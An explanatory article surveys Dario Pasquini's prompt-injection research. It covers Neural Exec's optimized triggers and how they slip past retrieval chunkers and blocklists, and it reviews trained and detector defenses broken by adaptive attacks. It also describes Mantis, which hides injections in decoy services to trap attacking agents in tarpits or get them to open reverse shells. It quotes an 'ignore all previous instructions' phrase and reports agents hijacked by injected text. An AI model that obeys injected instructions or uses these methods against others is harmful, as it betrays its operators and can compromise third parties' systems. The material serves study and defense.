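# Dario Pasquini on why applications and agents built on language models are insecure

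## Who Pasquini is and what prompt injection exploits

Dario Pasquini is a computer security researcher who studies attacks on software built around large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers now build LLMs into email assistants, search tools and systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Pasquini argues that such software shares a basic weakness, because the model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker who can add text to that material can therefore sometimes get the model to follow the attacker's instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection.

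### From passwords to language models

Pasquini came to the subject from password security, the topic of his 2021 doctoral thesis at Sapienza University of Rome. His publications up to 2023, as listed on the *Dario Pasquini* page of the computer-science bibliography dblp, are mainly about password guessing with neural networks and attacks on collaborative machine learning, in which several parties train a model together while each keeps its own data private. The papers on collaborative learning cover split learning, where client and server each hold part of the model; federated learning, where a server combines the clients' updates; and decentralized learning, which has no server.

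Pasquini's CV lists his next posts as the Swiss university EPFL, from October 2021; George Mason University in Virginia, from April 2024; and RSAC Labs, the research arm of the company behind the RSAC security conference, from November 2024. He was still at RSAC Labs when he gave an interview on CyberWire's podcast *Research Saturday 11.1.25* (2025). He was head of artificial intelligence at Cracken by the time RSAC published *Rotten Apples*, a 2026 blog post he co-wrote about an attack on Apple's on-device model.

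Cracken sells offensive-security tools, software that attacks a customer's systems, with permission, to find vulnerabilities before real attackers do. According to The Next Web's *Cracken opens self-serve access to its AI-powered offensive cybersecurity platform*, subscriptions start at $199 a month, and the company keeps its unrestricted attack model for enterprise customers. In August 2026 it released a free honeypot, a decoy system for detecting and countering AI-driven attackers. Pasquini therefore has a commercial interest in the view that AI systems are easy to break and that companies should pay for testing. His two main 2024 papers on prompt injection came out of universities before he joined Cracken, so this interest is mostly relevant to his later work.

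On his homepage, in a statement older than the Cracken post, Pasquini calls himself a "Semi-honest-model-unbeliever" who wants protections that go beyond "trust, ideal assumptions, and heuristic security definitions". The semi-honest model is a common assumption in cryptography that every participant follows the protocol and at most tries to learn something from the messages it receives, but real attackers do not follow protocols. Heuristic security definitions have a similar weakness, because a system can pass a rule-of-thumb test and still fall to an attack the test did not cover. Much of his work on language models questions heuristic defenses, the blocklists and filters that recognize known or typical attacks but guarantee nothing about new ones.

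At the RSAC Conference on 1 May 2025, Shintre and Pasquini (2025) presented Mantis, a system that turns prompt injection against attacking AI agents, in a talk titled *Hacking-Back the AI-Hacker*. Saurabh Shintre, the founder of Realm Labs, moderated and Pasquini spoke. (The conference page gives Pasquini's later Cracken title, but his CV places him at RSAC Labs that spring.) The abstract is mostly about Mantis. Its one general statement about the technology is that Mantis exploits "inherent vulnerabilities in LLMs". Calling the vulnerabilities "inherent" is a stronger claim than Pasquini usually makes in his papers.

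### How an application builds a prompt

An LLM-integrated application is any software that uses an LLM. It usually inserts a user's text into a prompt template, which the developer writes in advance with gaps for outside material.

A translation tool might use a template that begins "Translate the following text into French" and then leaves a gap for the text. A teacher pastes in a school worksheet that includes the line "Write a short poem about the sea." The tool puts the worksheet into the gap and sends the whole text to the model. The model should return the worksheet in French, with the line still asking pupils for a poem. If the model writes the poem itself, it has treated part of the data as an instruction. The teacher included the line innocently, but an attacker could add one on purpose to interfere with the tool. Treating every command in the text as suspect would not help, because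 worksheets, recipes and manuals consist largely of commands.

In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) call the developer's fixed text the instruction segment and the outside material the data segment. They write the finished prompt as Σ(κ), where Σ is the instruction segments and κ is the data. The notation separates the two, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it operates on.

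They divide the attacker's text as well. The payload, α, is the instruction the attacker wants carried out, in plain language. The execution trigger, Υ, is the text around the payload that makes the model treat it as an instruction. In the worksheet the request for a poem would be the payload, and without a trigger a model may well just translate it. Handwritten triggers typically start with line breaks or a row of repeated characters, so that the data appears to have ended, and then tell the model in ordinary English to drop its current task. (The Neural Exec project replaced these with triggers that an optimization algorithm finds.) For a complete success the authors give a condition, where G(x) is the model's output for the input x:

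G(Σ(Υ(α))) ≡ G(α)

The model must respond to the whole prompt as it would have responded to the payload alone. The sign ≡ means that the two outputs serve the attacker's purpose equally well, though their wording may differ.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the model's own input, such as a chat window. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to that input and instead plants text in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. The victim is then usually an ordinary user who asked for a summary and had no reason to look for hidden text in the source. Some researchers call indirect injection "stored" injection, after the form of cross-site scripting in which a website keeps an attacker's code and serves it to later visitors.

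The attack became widely known in 2022, when people showed on social media that one manually written sentence could make a model abandon its task. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published the first formal study the same year. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form and surveyed what it could do to applications and agents.

Outside text often reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Pasquini and colleagues describe as the backbone of current LLM-integrated applications. RAG spares the model from reading a whole book or website for each question, and it works in four steps:

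1. A program called a chunker cuts the documents into pieces of limited size, preferably at paragraph or sentence boundaries.
2. A second model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores chunk and vector together.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system picks the k chunks whose vectors lie closest, usually by cosine similarity or dot product.
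4. The application puts those chunks and the question into a prompt template and sends the result to the model.

RAG brings in text from sources the user may never have opened, which gives an attacker more places to plant an injection. But an injection that works on the model itself may still fail if the chunker splits it in two or the retrieval step leaves it out as irrelevant to the question.

### What changes when the model can act

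Prompt injection can do some harm even in a translation tool. Pasquini and his co-authors show a translation prompt that, after injection, produces a message urging the user to log in to a bank through a link the attacker chose. This attack works only if the user believes the message and clicks. When software acts on the model's output directly, the attack no longer depends on the user. The Neural Exec paper cites a 2023 entry in a public catalogue of software flaws about LLMMathChain, a component that ran model output as Python code, which let an attacker run arbitrary code.

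Agents go further in this direction. An agent is a language model in a loop, with tools such as a command line or a browser. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, the paper that introduced Mantis, describe three stages in each round: the agent assesses the situation and plans, carries out an action, then analyzes the response and adjusts. They write one round as

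A(obj, envᵗ, t) → envᵗ⁺¹

where A is the agent, obj its objective and envᵗ the state of its surroundings at round t. The agent's chosen action, aᵗ, moves those surroundings to the next state. The loop runs until the agent reaches its objective or uses up its allowance of rounds or time.

Every response from a tool is a new data segment, so a long task gives an attacker many openings. An agent also has to act on what it reads to be useful, whereas the text given to a translation tool should never affect which task the tool performs. If a log reports a full disk, an agent in charge of the server should do something about it. Anyone who controls part of what an agent reads therefore has some influence over what it does next, even without injecting a prompt. Mantis uses that influence against attackers. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes attacks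 on agents that maintain IT systems. The attacks arrive through telemetry, the data such systems record about their own operation.

### The claim about data and instructions

Pasquini's central claim, made with his co-authors in the background section of the Neural Exec paper, is that prompt injection works because nothing in a prompt clearly separates data from instructions. The model has "no predefined method to differentiate between data and instructions", so whether it treats a passage as context or as a command depends entirely on the meaning and context of the prompt. An attacker tries to write data that the model will treat as instructions.

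In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types database code into a web form, and the database runs it. The standard fix is to send the query and the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never runs the contents as code, even if they look like a command. If an LLM receives its instructions and outside data in one sequence, nothing guarantees that it won't follow commands in the data.

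Many models are trained with special tags that show where an instruction begins and ends, but Pasquini and colleagues find these tags a weak barrier. If an application fails to strip them from outside text, an attacker can use them to open a new instruction segment. Strings that only resemble the tags can have a similar effect. The model has learned from examples what the tags usually mean, and nothing in its design forces it to obey only the text inside them.

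How much follows from this depends on whether Pasquini is read as making a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that current models lack a reliable separation between instructions and data. Successful attacks support this claim, and a new model that withstood determined attackers would count against it. The stronger claim is that no system built on a language model could ever have such a separation. Successful attacks can't establish this, however many there are, because they show only that particular systems failed. Establishing it would require an argument that covers every possible design.

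In outline, the argument is that a model that follows free-form requests has to work out from meaning what someone wants, that any process that works from meaning will make mistakes, and that attackers can search for those mistakes. The best reply is that the application knows which text is Σ and which is κ, in Pasquini's notation, when it fills in the template, and loses the distinction only by joining them into one string. A different design might pass that knowledge to the model, or use it outside the model to limit what the software may do after reading untrusted text. This reply is strong for the translation tool and weaker for agents, whose actions have to depend partly on what they read. Neither 2024 paper is an attempt to settle the matter.

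Their wording fits the weaker thesis. "No predefined method" describes how models work and leaves open whether someone could build one in. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that future models encode the instruction tags as distinct special tokens, which they call a more robust approach, and in their conclusion they hope for "more general and robust mitigation techniques". They use "inherent limitation" only for defenses that look up known triggers in a dictionary, not for language models or defenses in general.

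The Mantis paper is less consistent. Pasquini and colleagues open its conclusion with the "inherent vulnerabilities of LLMs", but then say that the method's success depends largely on whether attackers can modify their models to avoid prompt injection. They treat defenses designed for agents as an open problem and expect Mantis to stay useful "as long as such vulnerabilities persist". A flaw that might not persist is inherent only in a loose sense, perhaps that it comes from how people build these models now. RSAC's post *Rotten Apples* makes the sweeping claim that "all AI models are susceptible to adversarial inputs", but only in passing, as something readers already know, and the claim is also about existing models. The abstract of the 2025 talk uses the word "inherent" without the qualifications. Read literally, it comes closest to the stronger thesis, but it gives no argument for it.

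## 2024: finding injections by optimization, and what that means for filters

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso published Neural Exec in March 2024. It treats writing an execution trigger as a search over tokens. The search can produce text that looks nothing like the phrases people tend to write, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions, so filters that look for those phrases can miss it.

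### How the search works

An injection succeeds completely when the model answers the whole prompt as it would answer the payload alone. This condition is awkward to use in a search because it either holds or fails. A trigger that almost works scores the same as a useless one, so the search can't use the score to choose the next change.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore maximize a probability instead:

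E[ P( G(α) | Σ(g ← Υ(α)) ) ]

They first run the payload α alone and record the model's answer, G(α). Then they wrap the trigger around the payload, place both inside innocent text g, put that text into a prompt, and compute how likely the model is to produce the recorded answer. E is the average over many payloads, prompts and innocent texts.

In the worksheet example, the recorded answer would be a poem about the sea. Suppose the model gives the poem's first word a probability of 0.001 under the current trigger, and changing one token raises this to 0.003. The tool still returns a French translation with either trigger, so both attacks fail, but the new trigger scores higher on the objective and the search can continue from it. The actual objective sums log-probabilities over the whole answer and gives the early tokens the most weight.

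The search adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm inserts the current trigger into a batch of prompts and computes a gradient, which estimates how much each possible token swap would improve the objective.
2. For each position in the trigger, it draws replacements at random from the most promising tokens. This gives a set of candidate triggers.
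3. It runs the candidates on the same batch, because the gradient is only an estimate, and keeps the best one for the next round.

A run usually takes 150 to 250 rounds. Each round uses a new batch, drawn from about a million possible prompts for tasks such as translation, summarization and documenting code, and from roughly 50,000 instructions that serve as payloads. Because the batch changes, a trigger that depends on the wording of one prompt soon loses its advantage, and the triggers that survive tend to work on prompts and payloads the search never used. The attacker can therefore run the search once, attach the trigger to any payload, and use it against an application whose prompt template the attacker has never seen.

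### Getting through retrieval

Handwritten triggers often fail in retrieval-augmented generation because they rely on line breaks, where chunkers tend to split text. Pasquini and his co-authors excluded the newline token from the search so that the trigger and payload fit on one line.

The chunk also has to look relevant to the user's question. An attacker can do this by surrounding the injection with text on the expected topic, which the paper calls guide-text. During the search, the algorithm put the injection at random positions in many guide-texts so that the finished trigger would work in any of them. When choosing between candidates, it also penalized each one by how far the injection moved the guide-text's embedding. Computing this penalty takes only the embedding model's outputs, not its weights.

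### What the 2024 tests found

Pasquini and colleagues tested triggers of 20 tokens, 15 before the payload and 5 after it, on four open models: Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenChat 3.5. They optimized one trigger for each model and compared it with 12 handwritten ones on 100 prompts and payloads not used in the search. The optimized triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average, at least twice the rate of the best handwritten trigger.

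The 91% includes partial successes, in which the model carried out the payload but also did its original task. Mixtral, one of the four targets, also judged whether each attack had worked, using a grading prompt that the team had checked by hand on 20 examples. These two points probably don't explain the twofold gap, because the handwritten triggers were graded the same way. The handwritten triggers could also use line breaks in this test, which the optimized triggers could not.

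In a separate simulation of retrieval, the optimized triggers and their payloads reached the model intact about 80% of the time with chunks of 500 characters, a common default. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough end-to-end rate:

0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73

The 73% is calculated as if surviving retrieval and working on the model were independent, but they may not be. For example, a long payload is more likely to be cut in two. If long payloads are also harder to trigger, the payloads that survive will be easier to trigger than average, and the true rate will be higher than 73%. In one respect, the retrieval test made things easier for the attacker: the guide-text was always the passage that belonged to the user's question, and an attacker who guessed the wrong topic would do worse.

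The team also tried the attack on HuggingChat, a live public chatbot with web search. They hid a harmless injection on Pasquini's homepage, with instructions to persuade the user that Pasquini did not exist. They then asked HuggingChat who he was, and the attack worked on every chat model the service hosted.

These results come from small models of early 2024, and the search needs white-box access to the model's weights. Triggers transferred poorly to other models. The one made for OpenChat did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other open models, although a Mistral trigger kept working on five fine-tuned versions of Mistral. Starting the search from a handwritten trigger improved transfer but made the result slightly less effective on the original target. The paper did not test Neural Exec itself on GPT-4. It tested a trigger that the authors wrote by hand after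 studying the optimized ones. That trigger succeeded about five times as often as earlier handwritten triggers, so some of what the search found carried over to a closed model.

### The argument against blocklists

A blocklist is useful if future attacks resemble the ones it lists. Two triggers for the same Mistral model, made with the same settings but different random seeds, worked equally well and shared only 5% of their tokens. Pasquini and colleagues infer that working triggers are numerous and varied, and that no dictionary of known ones can cover them all.

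The only evidence for how large the space of triggers is comes from a handful of examples, and more research is needed, according to the paper. But little more evidence is needed to argue against blocklists, because an attacker needs only one trigger that is missing from the list and can look for another by running the search again with a new seed.

The argument is weaker against a detector that learns general features of attacks. Triggers with few tokens in common can still be alike in other ways. The paper lists two recurring patterns, stray fragments of program code and strings that imitate the formatting tags around instructions, and suggests using both as warning signs. A detector that learned them might catch a trigger it had never seen. To evade it, the attacker would have to include the detector in the search, much as Neural Exec includes a penalty from the embedding model. The 2024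 paper did not test whether that works.

We also can't infer much from the variety of triggers about a model trained to ignore instructions in data, because all the triggers in the paper worked on models without such training. Consistent with this, the paper recommends that applications filter out near copies of the formatting tags as well as the tags themselves, and that future models use special tokens that ordinary text can't produce if the application handles that text properly.

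### Training a model to separate instructions from data

A group at Berkeley was already working on such a design, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), in which the application passes the instruction and the data separately. A front end marks the boundary between them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The group trains the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples whose data contains an extra instruction, which the correct response ignores.

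StruQ limited handwritten attacks to a success rate of at most 2%, with almost no loss in the quality of the model's answers. The group also tried attacks that imitated the delimiters, the weakness that Neural Exec had exposed. These worked in 61% to 92% of cases on an undefended Llama model, and in 1% or fewer against StruQ. The reserved tokens may explain only part of this result, because a version with ordinary text delimiters, the same kind of training and a filter also held such attacks to 1%.

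Optimized attacks did much better against StruQ, which lowered GCG's success rate on Llama from 97% to 58%. This version of GCG computes a new string for every example, using about 256,000 queries each time, so it takes more computation per attack than reusing a Neural Exec trigger. Chen and colleagues wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

The same group followed StruQ with SecAlign, which trains on pairs of answers and teaches the model to prefer the one that ignores the injection. The SecAlign paper reported that GCG beat StruQ in only 4% of cases on Llama-3 and 15% on Mistral, and almost never beat SecAlign. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) repeated the experiment and got 42% and 88% for StruQ, and 6% and 18% for SecAlign. The original code had optimized the attack under one prompt template and tested it under another, which probably made the attack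 look weaker than it was. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), plain GCG broke StruQ on 23 of 40 examples with Llama-3 and 28 of 40 with Mistral. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), GCG scored 0.72 out of 1 against SecAlign on one of the two benchmarks.

All of these attacks used the defended model's weights. When *OET* (2025) tested transferred GCG strings on StruQ, the strings failed completely on six of eight datasets and succeeded 28% and 43% of the time on the other two. So GCG was a much smaller threat when the attacker lacked the weights, and in early 2025 it was reasonable to think that trained separation might be enough in practice.

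A later version, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), reports low success rates for fixed attacks on newer models. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office, banking and travel tasks, the rate for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. But some of the low figures for this family of defenses depend on the scoring. *Heads of Security* (2026) reran SecAlign's own test on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, and found that 90% to 95% of the defended model's outputs were invalid. The test counted all of these as failed attacks, although an invalid output doesn't show that the model can resist an injection. The defense still helped in a format that suited the model better, where the attack succeeded 5% of the time, against 16% without the defense.

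### Learned detectors

A detector is a second, usually smaller model that flags suspicious inputs without changing the main model. It is easier to deploy than retraining, but a detector that checks all of an application's traffic must raise very few false alarms, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a detector with this in mind. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless inputs, it caught 65.3% of injections. PromptGuard, a well-known earlier detector, caught 9.4% at the same setting. If a service received a million requests a day and 1,000 contained injections, PromptShield would catch about 650 of the injections, miss about 350, and also block about 1,000 harmless requests.

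That is a large improvement over PromptGuard and shows that a detector can generalize beyond a list of strings. But Jacob and colleagues left out optimized attacks such as GCG because they take a lot of compute, so their result doesn't show whether the detector would catch Neural Exec's triggers.

### When the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested both approaches against attackers who knew which defense they faced. The 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

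Their automated attacks all ran in a loop that proposed injections, scored them against the defended system, and used the best ones to propose more. In some attacks, a language model wrote the candidates and learned from their scores by reinforcement learning. In others, it revised the most successful candidates. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Two of the 12 defenses were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The table gives the results that Nasr and colleagues report for the other ten, which were tested against prompt injection.

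| Defense | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasize the trusted instructions in the prompt | Above 95% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Success in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% success |
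| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Gives a detector model a secret task that an injection should disrupt | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different task and compares its actions | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable, because the team kept each defense's own benchmark where it could. The useful comparison is between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defense. Meta-SecAlign's reported rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the adaptive attack reached 96% in the same setting.

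These results support Pasquini's distrust of heuristic defenses, but for a different reason. His argument in the 2024 paper rested on the variety of triggers, whereas the defenses in the table failed because attackers could search directly for injections that got past them. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based methods like the one behind Neural Exec "still unreliable" and recommend searching over readable text instead. Many of their successful injections were fluent sentences with no obvious sign of an attack, so a detector can't flag them without also flagging a lot of ordinary writing.

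The test was deliberately hard on the defenses. It assumed plenty of computing power, and the attack on the detectors used each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often couldn't see. The authors still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attackers, but they reject calling a defense robust just because it stopped a fixed list of old attacks.

### Results from 2026

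Adaptive attacks became easier to run in 2026. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections using only the target's replies, not its weights. They trained it on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. Against an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, it succeeded on 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks, and almost every time when given ten attempts. Simple fixed attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time. Like a Neural Exec trigger, the trained attacker worked on tasks it had not seen, but it did not need white-box access, a requirement that had limited the 2024 method.

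The same study compared seven other defenses, including three detectors, and found none that both resisted the attack and left the application useful. The stricter ones blocked harmless text along with the attacks. *BASIS* (2026), a later detector, uses a model's internal attention signals to predict whether an injection would succeed, not just whether one is present. It reports strong protection and fewer false alarms in tests that included adaptive attacks.

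The best evidence for trained separation so far comes from Berkeley again. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, argue that earlier training methods failed because they graded each answer as a whole. If a model answers the user's question and then also obeys the injection, a single grade can't tell it which part was wrong. SecOPD grades every token z with the difference

A = log P_teacher(z | clean input) − log P_student(z | attacked input)

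The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that receives the same task with the injection removed. The student, the model in training, receives the task with the injection. Tokens score well if the teacher also assigns them high probability, and poorly if they make sense only as a reply to the injection. This is close to the reverse of the Neural Exec objective. Neural Exec holds the model fixed and changes the text until the model gives the payload's answer, while SecOPD changes the model until it answers as though the payload were absent.

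Peng and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave each attacker ten attempts per example. The attackers succeeded on 97.9% of examples without a defense, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. Average performance on ordinary tasks matched the undefended model's. Nasr and colleagues had concluded that training on a fixed set of simple attacks doesn't protect against adaptive ones. SecOPD's training data was also mostly simple inserted instructions, so at least part of the earlier failure seems to have come from the training method.

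The 9.0% is from a text benchmark, where attacks still succeeded on about 92 of the 1,024 examples. On AgentDojo the team tried only a fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time. What happened with Meta-SecAlign is a reason not to read much into that number. SecOPD also needs the application to label trusted and untrusted text correctly, and the team says they "do not claim to solve prompt injection".

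Large developers have started to train their models against adaptive attackers. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used it in training its production models. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that GPT-Red learned by playing against a range of defending models that trained at the same time. OpenAI reports that on its hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. This ratio doesn't show how often either model failed, and it covers only direct injection, whereas most of Pasquini's work is about text that arrives through a third party.

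*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each reply before the user saw it, let none through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a rule that a programmer can state exactly, such as never revealing a particular password. It is much harder to write one for an agent that has to decide which of many permitted actions the user would want.

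## 2024: using prompt injection against attacking AI agents

In October 2024 Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese released Mantis, a system that uses prompt injection to defend a computer. An AI agent attacking a server has to read the server's replies to decide what to try next, so the server's owner can put instructions in them.

Other researchers independently had a similar idea at about the same time. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) traces it to late 2024, when Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov built a honeypot that used prompt injections to get attacking agents to reveal themselves. Mantis, by contrast, tries to make the agent spoil its own attack.

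### Decoys, tarpit and counterstrike

Mantis protects a machine by adding decoys, which are fake services that look easy to break into. The main ones are a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web application whose login page is vulnerable to SQL injection. Agents tend to attack whichever service looks weakest, so Mantis can also hide a hint about a vulnerability in a decoy's banner, the short text that identifies a service.

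Mantis sends an injection only after an agent has exploited a decoy. Once the agent logs in to the file server or gets past the web login, the decoy notifies a component called the injection manager, which writes an injection and puts it in the decoy's reply. Honest visitors are therefore unlikely to trigger one. Mantis also hides the text from people, using formatting codes that terminals obey without displaying and comments that web browsers don't show. A human attacker who inspects the decoy beforehand sees an ordinary service, but the agent reads the raw reply, which includes the hidden text.

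The defender chooses in advance what the injection should achieve. One option is a tarpit, which wastes the attacker's time and money. The injection sends the agent to a fake file system and tells it to search there for data it needs to finish the attack. Mantis creates new subdirectories whenever the agent opens one, gives them promising names such as "credentials_dump", and repeats the instruction with each listing. A listing can contain thousands of directories, and model providers charge by the amount of text, so the attacker pays for the agent to read all of them. The cost varied a lot between agents and was higher for one that copied recent results back into every prompt than for one that cut off long inputs.

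The other option is a counterstrike, in which Mantis uses the injection to try to make the agent run a command on its own machine that opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the defender can control that machine. Agents were more likely to reject plainly malicious commands, so Mantis gets them to open the connection indirectly. A human defender could then take over the connection, for instance to collect evidence about the attacker.

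### Why the wording follows the agent's goal

Neural Exec triggers were poorly suited to this job because each works mainly on one model, and the defender doesn't know which model is attacking. Mantis instead draws at random from a pool of short handwritten triggers, which describe the target as almost compromised and present the payload as the final step. Pasquini and his co-authors found that these worked better than the familiar "ignore all previous instructions", and they attribute this to the agent's momentum after breaking into the decoy.

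The difference makes sense because an "ignore" trigger works only if the model abandons the task its operator set and follows a stranger's instructions instead. A trigger that fits the goal leaves the task in place, so the payload only has to look like a sensible next step. Attacking agents are especially exposed to this second kind of trigger because their job is to follow up clues on the target.

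This kind of trigger is also close to ordinary deception. A planted file that gives a false location for the passwords can mislead an agent without containing any instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would not detect it.

### Identifying the model with LLMmap

The Mantis paper suggests that a defender could identify the attacker's model with LLMmap, a tool the same three researchers released in July 2024, and then use a trigger tailored to that model. They designed the tool for attackers who want to know which model an application uses (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024, *LLMmap*). Neural Exec triggers transfer poorly between models, but if the application's model is open, the attacker can download a copy and optimize a trigger on it.

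Asking the application which model it uses is unreliable. Few of the models gave their correct name, and many gave a wrong one, usually because their training data included text from other companies' models. The model SOLAR, for example, gave its name as GPT-3. The application's developer can also instruct the model to give a false name.

LLMmap therefore looks for questions with two properties. Different models should answer them differently, and the same model should answer them in much the same way wherever it runs. In the paper's notation, a good query q makes the first of these averages large and the second small:

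E[ d( LLMᵥ(q), LLMᵥ′(q) ) ]

E[ d( s(LLMᵥ(q)), s′(LLMᵥ(q)) ) ]

Here d measures how far apart two answers are, v and v′ are different model versions, and s and s′ are different setups. A setup includes the developer's hidden instructions, the randomness of the output and the use of RAG. Harmful requests are useful queries because models word their refusals differently and refuse under almost any setup. "Who created you?" is also useful, even when the answer is false, because each model tends to repeat its own mistake. Other queries mix several languages in one sentence.

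From a pool of about 50 queries, the team selected eight that worked well together. A small neural network, trained on simulated applications with many different setups, identifies the model from the eight answers. It identified the correct version among 42 more than 95% of the time. In another mode, LLMmap turns the answers into a vector and compares it with a database of known models, so users can add a new model without retraining the network.

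The 95% applies to models the network has been trained on. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), other researchers tried LLMmap on the harder problem of matching a model to the parent it came from. Its first guess was right for 5 of 22 models.

The Mantis paper proposes this use of LLMmap but doesn't test it, and it is hard to see how it would work. LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions, but an attacking agent doesn't take questions from its target, so the defender would have to inject them. If the agent answered eight injected questions, it would already be following injected instructions, and the defender would hardly need a better trigger. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues now say that LLMmap can't be applied to attacking agents, because the defender neither controls what the model reads nor sees what it writes.

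### The 2024 experiment

The team tested Mantis against three publicly available attack agents: PentestGPT, AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT. PentestGPT normally outputs commands for a human to type, so the team added a module that ran them automatically. The agents used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except HackingBuddyGPT, which supported only OpenAI's models.

The targets were three machines rated "very easy" on HackTheBox, a training site for security testers where an attacker proves success by finding a secret string called a flag. Easy machines were a reasonable choice, because an agent's failure is evidence that Mantis works only if the agent can succeed without it. When the team tried two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even with no defense. On an easy machine, the agent can also find a real weakness before it reaches the decoy.

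Each attack lasted at most 30 rounds, and the team ran each setup ten times. The defender won if the agent failed to get the flag and either opened a working reverse shell or stayed in the tarpit until the rounds ran out. The table pools the paper's results over agents, models and machines, with 150 runs in each row.

| Defense | Defender reached its goal | Attacker got the flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% |
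| File-server decoy, counterstrike | 99% | 0% |
| Web decoy, counterstrike | about 90% | 4% |
| File-server decoy, tarpit | 95% | 3% |

Overall, the defender reached its goal in about 95% of runs. Without a defense, attackers usually succeeded in 9 or 10 out of 10 runs, but with Mantis their success rate fell below 3%.

Mantis failed mainly when an agent gave up on the decoy before receiving the prompt injection. Breaking into the decoy web application required a correctly written SQL injection, and agents often got the command wrong. After a few failures, some moved on to another service. On one machine, the next most attractive service was the real, vulnerable one. The decoy file server required only an anonymous login, which probably explains its better results. Mantis therefore depends on the agent being competent enough to exploit the decoy. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, the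 web decoy led to a successful counterstrike in 8 of 10 runs on each machine, and the runs took two to three times as many rounds as with GPT-4.

Ten runs say little about any one setup. A defense that works 80% of the time will still win ten in a row about once in nine tries:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

So a score of 10 out of 10 for one agent and 9 for another doesn't show that Mantis works better against the first. The pooled figures are more reliable, but they apply only to these agents, machines and models. The experiments also compared Mantis with no defense at all. Some agents might have wasted their rounds on a decoy that contained no injection, so we can't tell how much of the fall in attackers' success came from the injections. The reverse shells are better evidence that the injections worked, because an agent would have no reason to open one without being told to. The paper says agents would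 explore the tarpit indefinitely, but the experiments couldn't test this because they gave each agent at most 30 rounds.

### Evidence from another group, and what agents can do about it

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found the same weakness in CAI, a framework for building security-testing agents. They set up a malicious web server and tried 14 kinds of injection ten times each. When the agent had no protection, 128 of the 140 attempts hijacked it, in about 20 seconds on average. In one of their examples, CAI had already labeled the server's reply as data, but the agent still followed the injection.

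They then added four layers of protection:

1. The agent runs its commands in a container, which separates them from the rest of the computer.
2. A filter checks what comes back from web requests and labels it as outside data.
3. The system refuses to save scripts that contain certain disguised commands.
4. Further checks, some by pattern and some by a language model, inspect the agent's inputs and the commands it wants to run.

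With all four layers in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. An operator of an attacking agent could adopt them too, so this is evidence that Mantis's approach works on unprotected agents and that attackers can resist it. But the makers of CAI tested their defense against injections they already knew about, and given the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues, blocking every injection on a fixed list is weak evidence that a defense works. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect new model abilities to create ways around it.

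### Objections to hitting back

The counterstrike did best in the experiment, but it is the hardest part of Mantis to justify. In the United States and many other countries, breaking into someone else's computer can be a crime, even in response to an attack from it. Attackers also often work through hijacked computers, so the machine may belong to an innocent third party. The Mantis paper acknowledges that hacking back raises legal and ethical concerns, and presents the tarpit as the more general option. The tarpit runs on the defender's own system, so it doesn't involve breaking into anyone else's.

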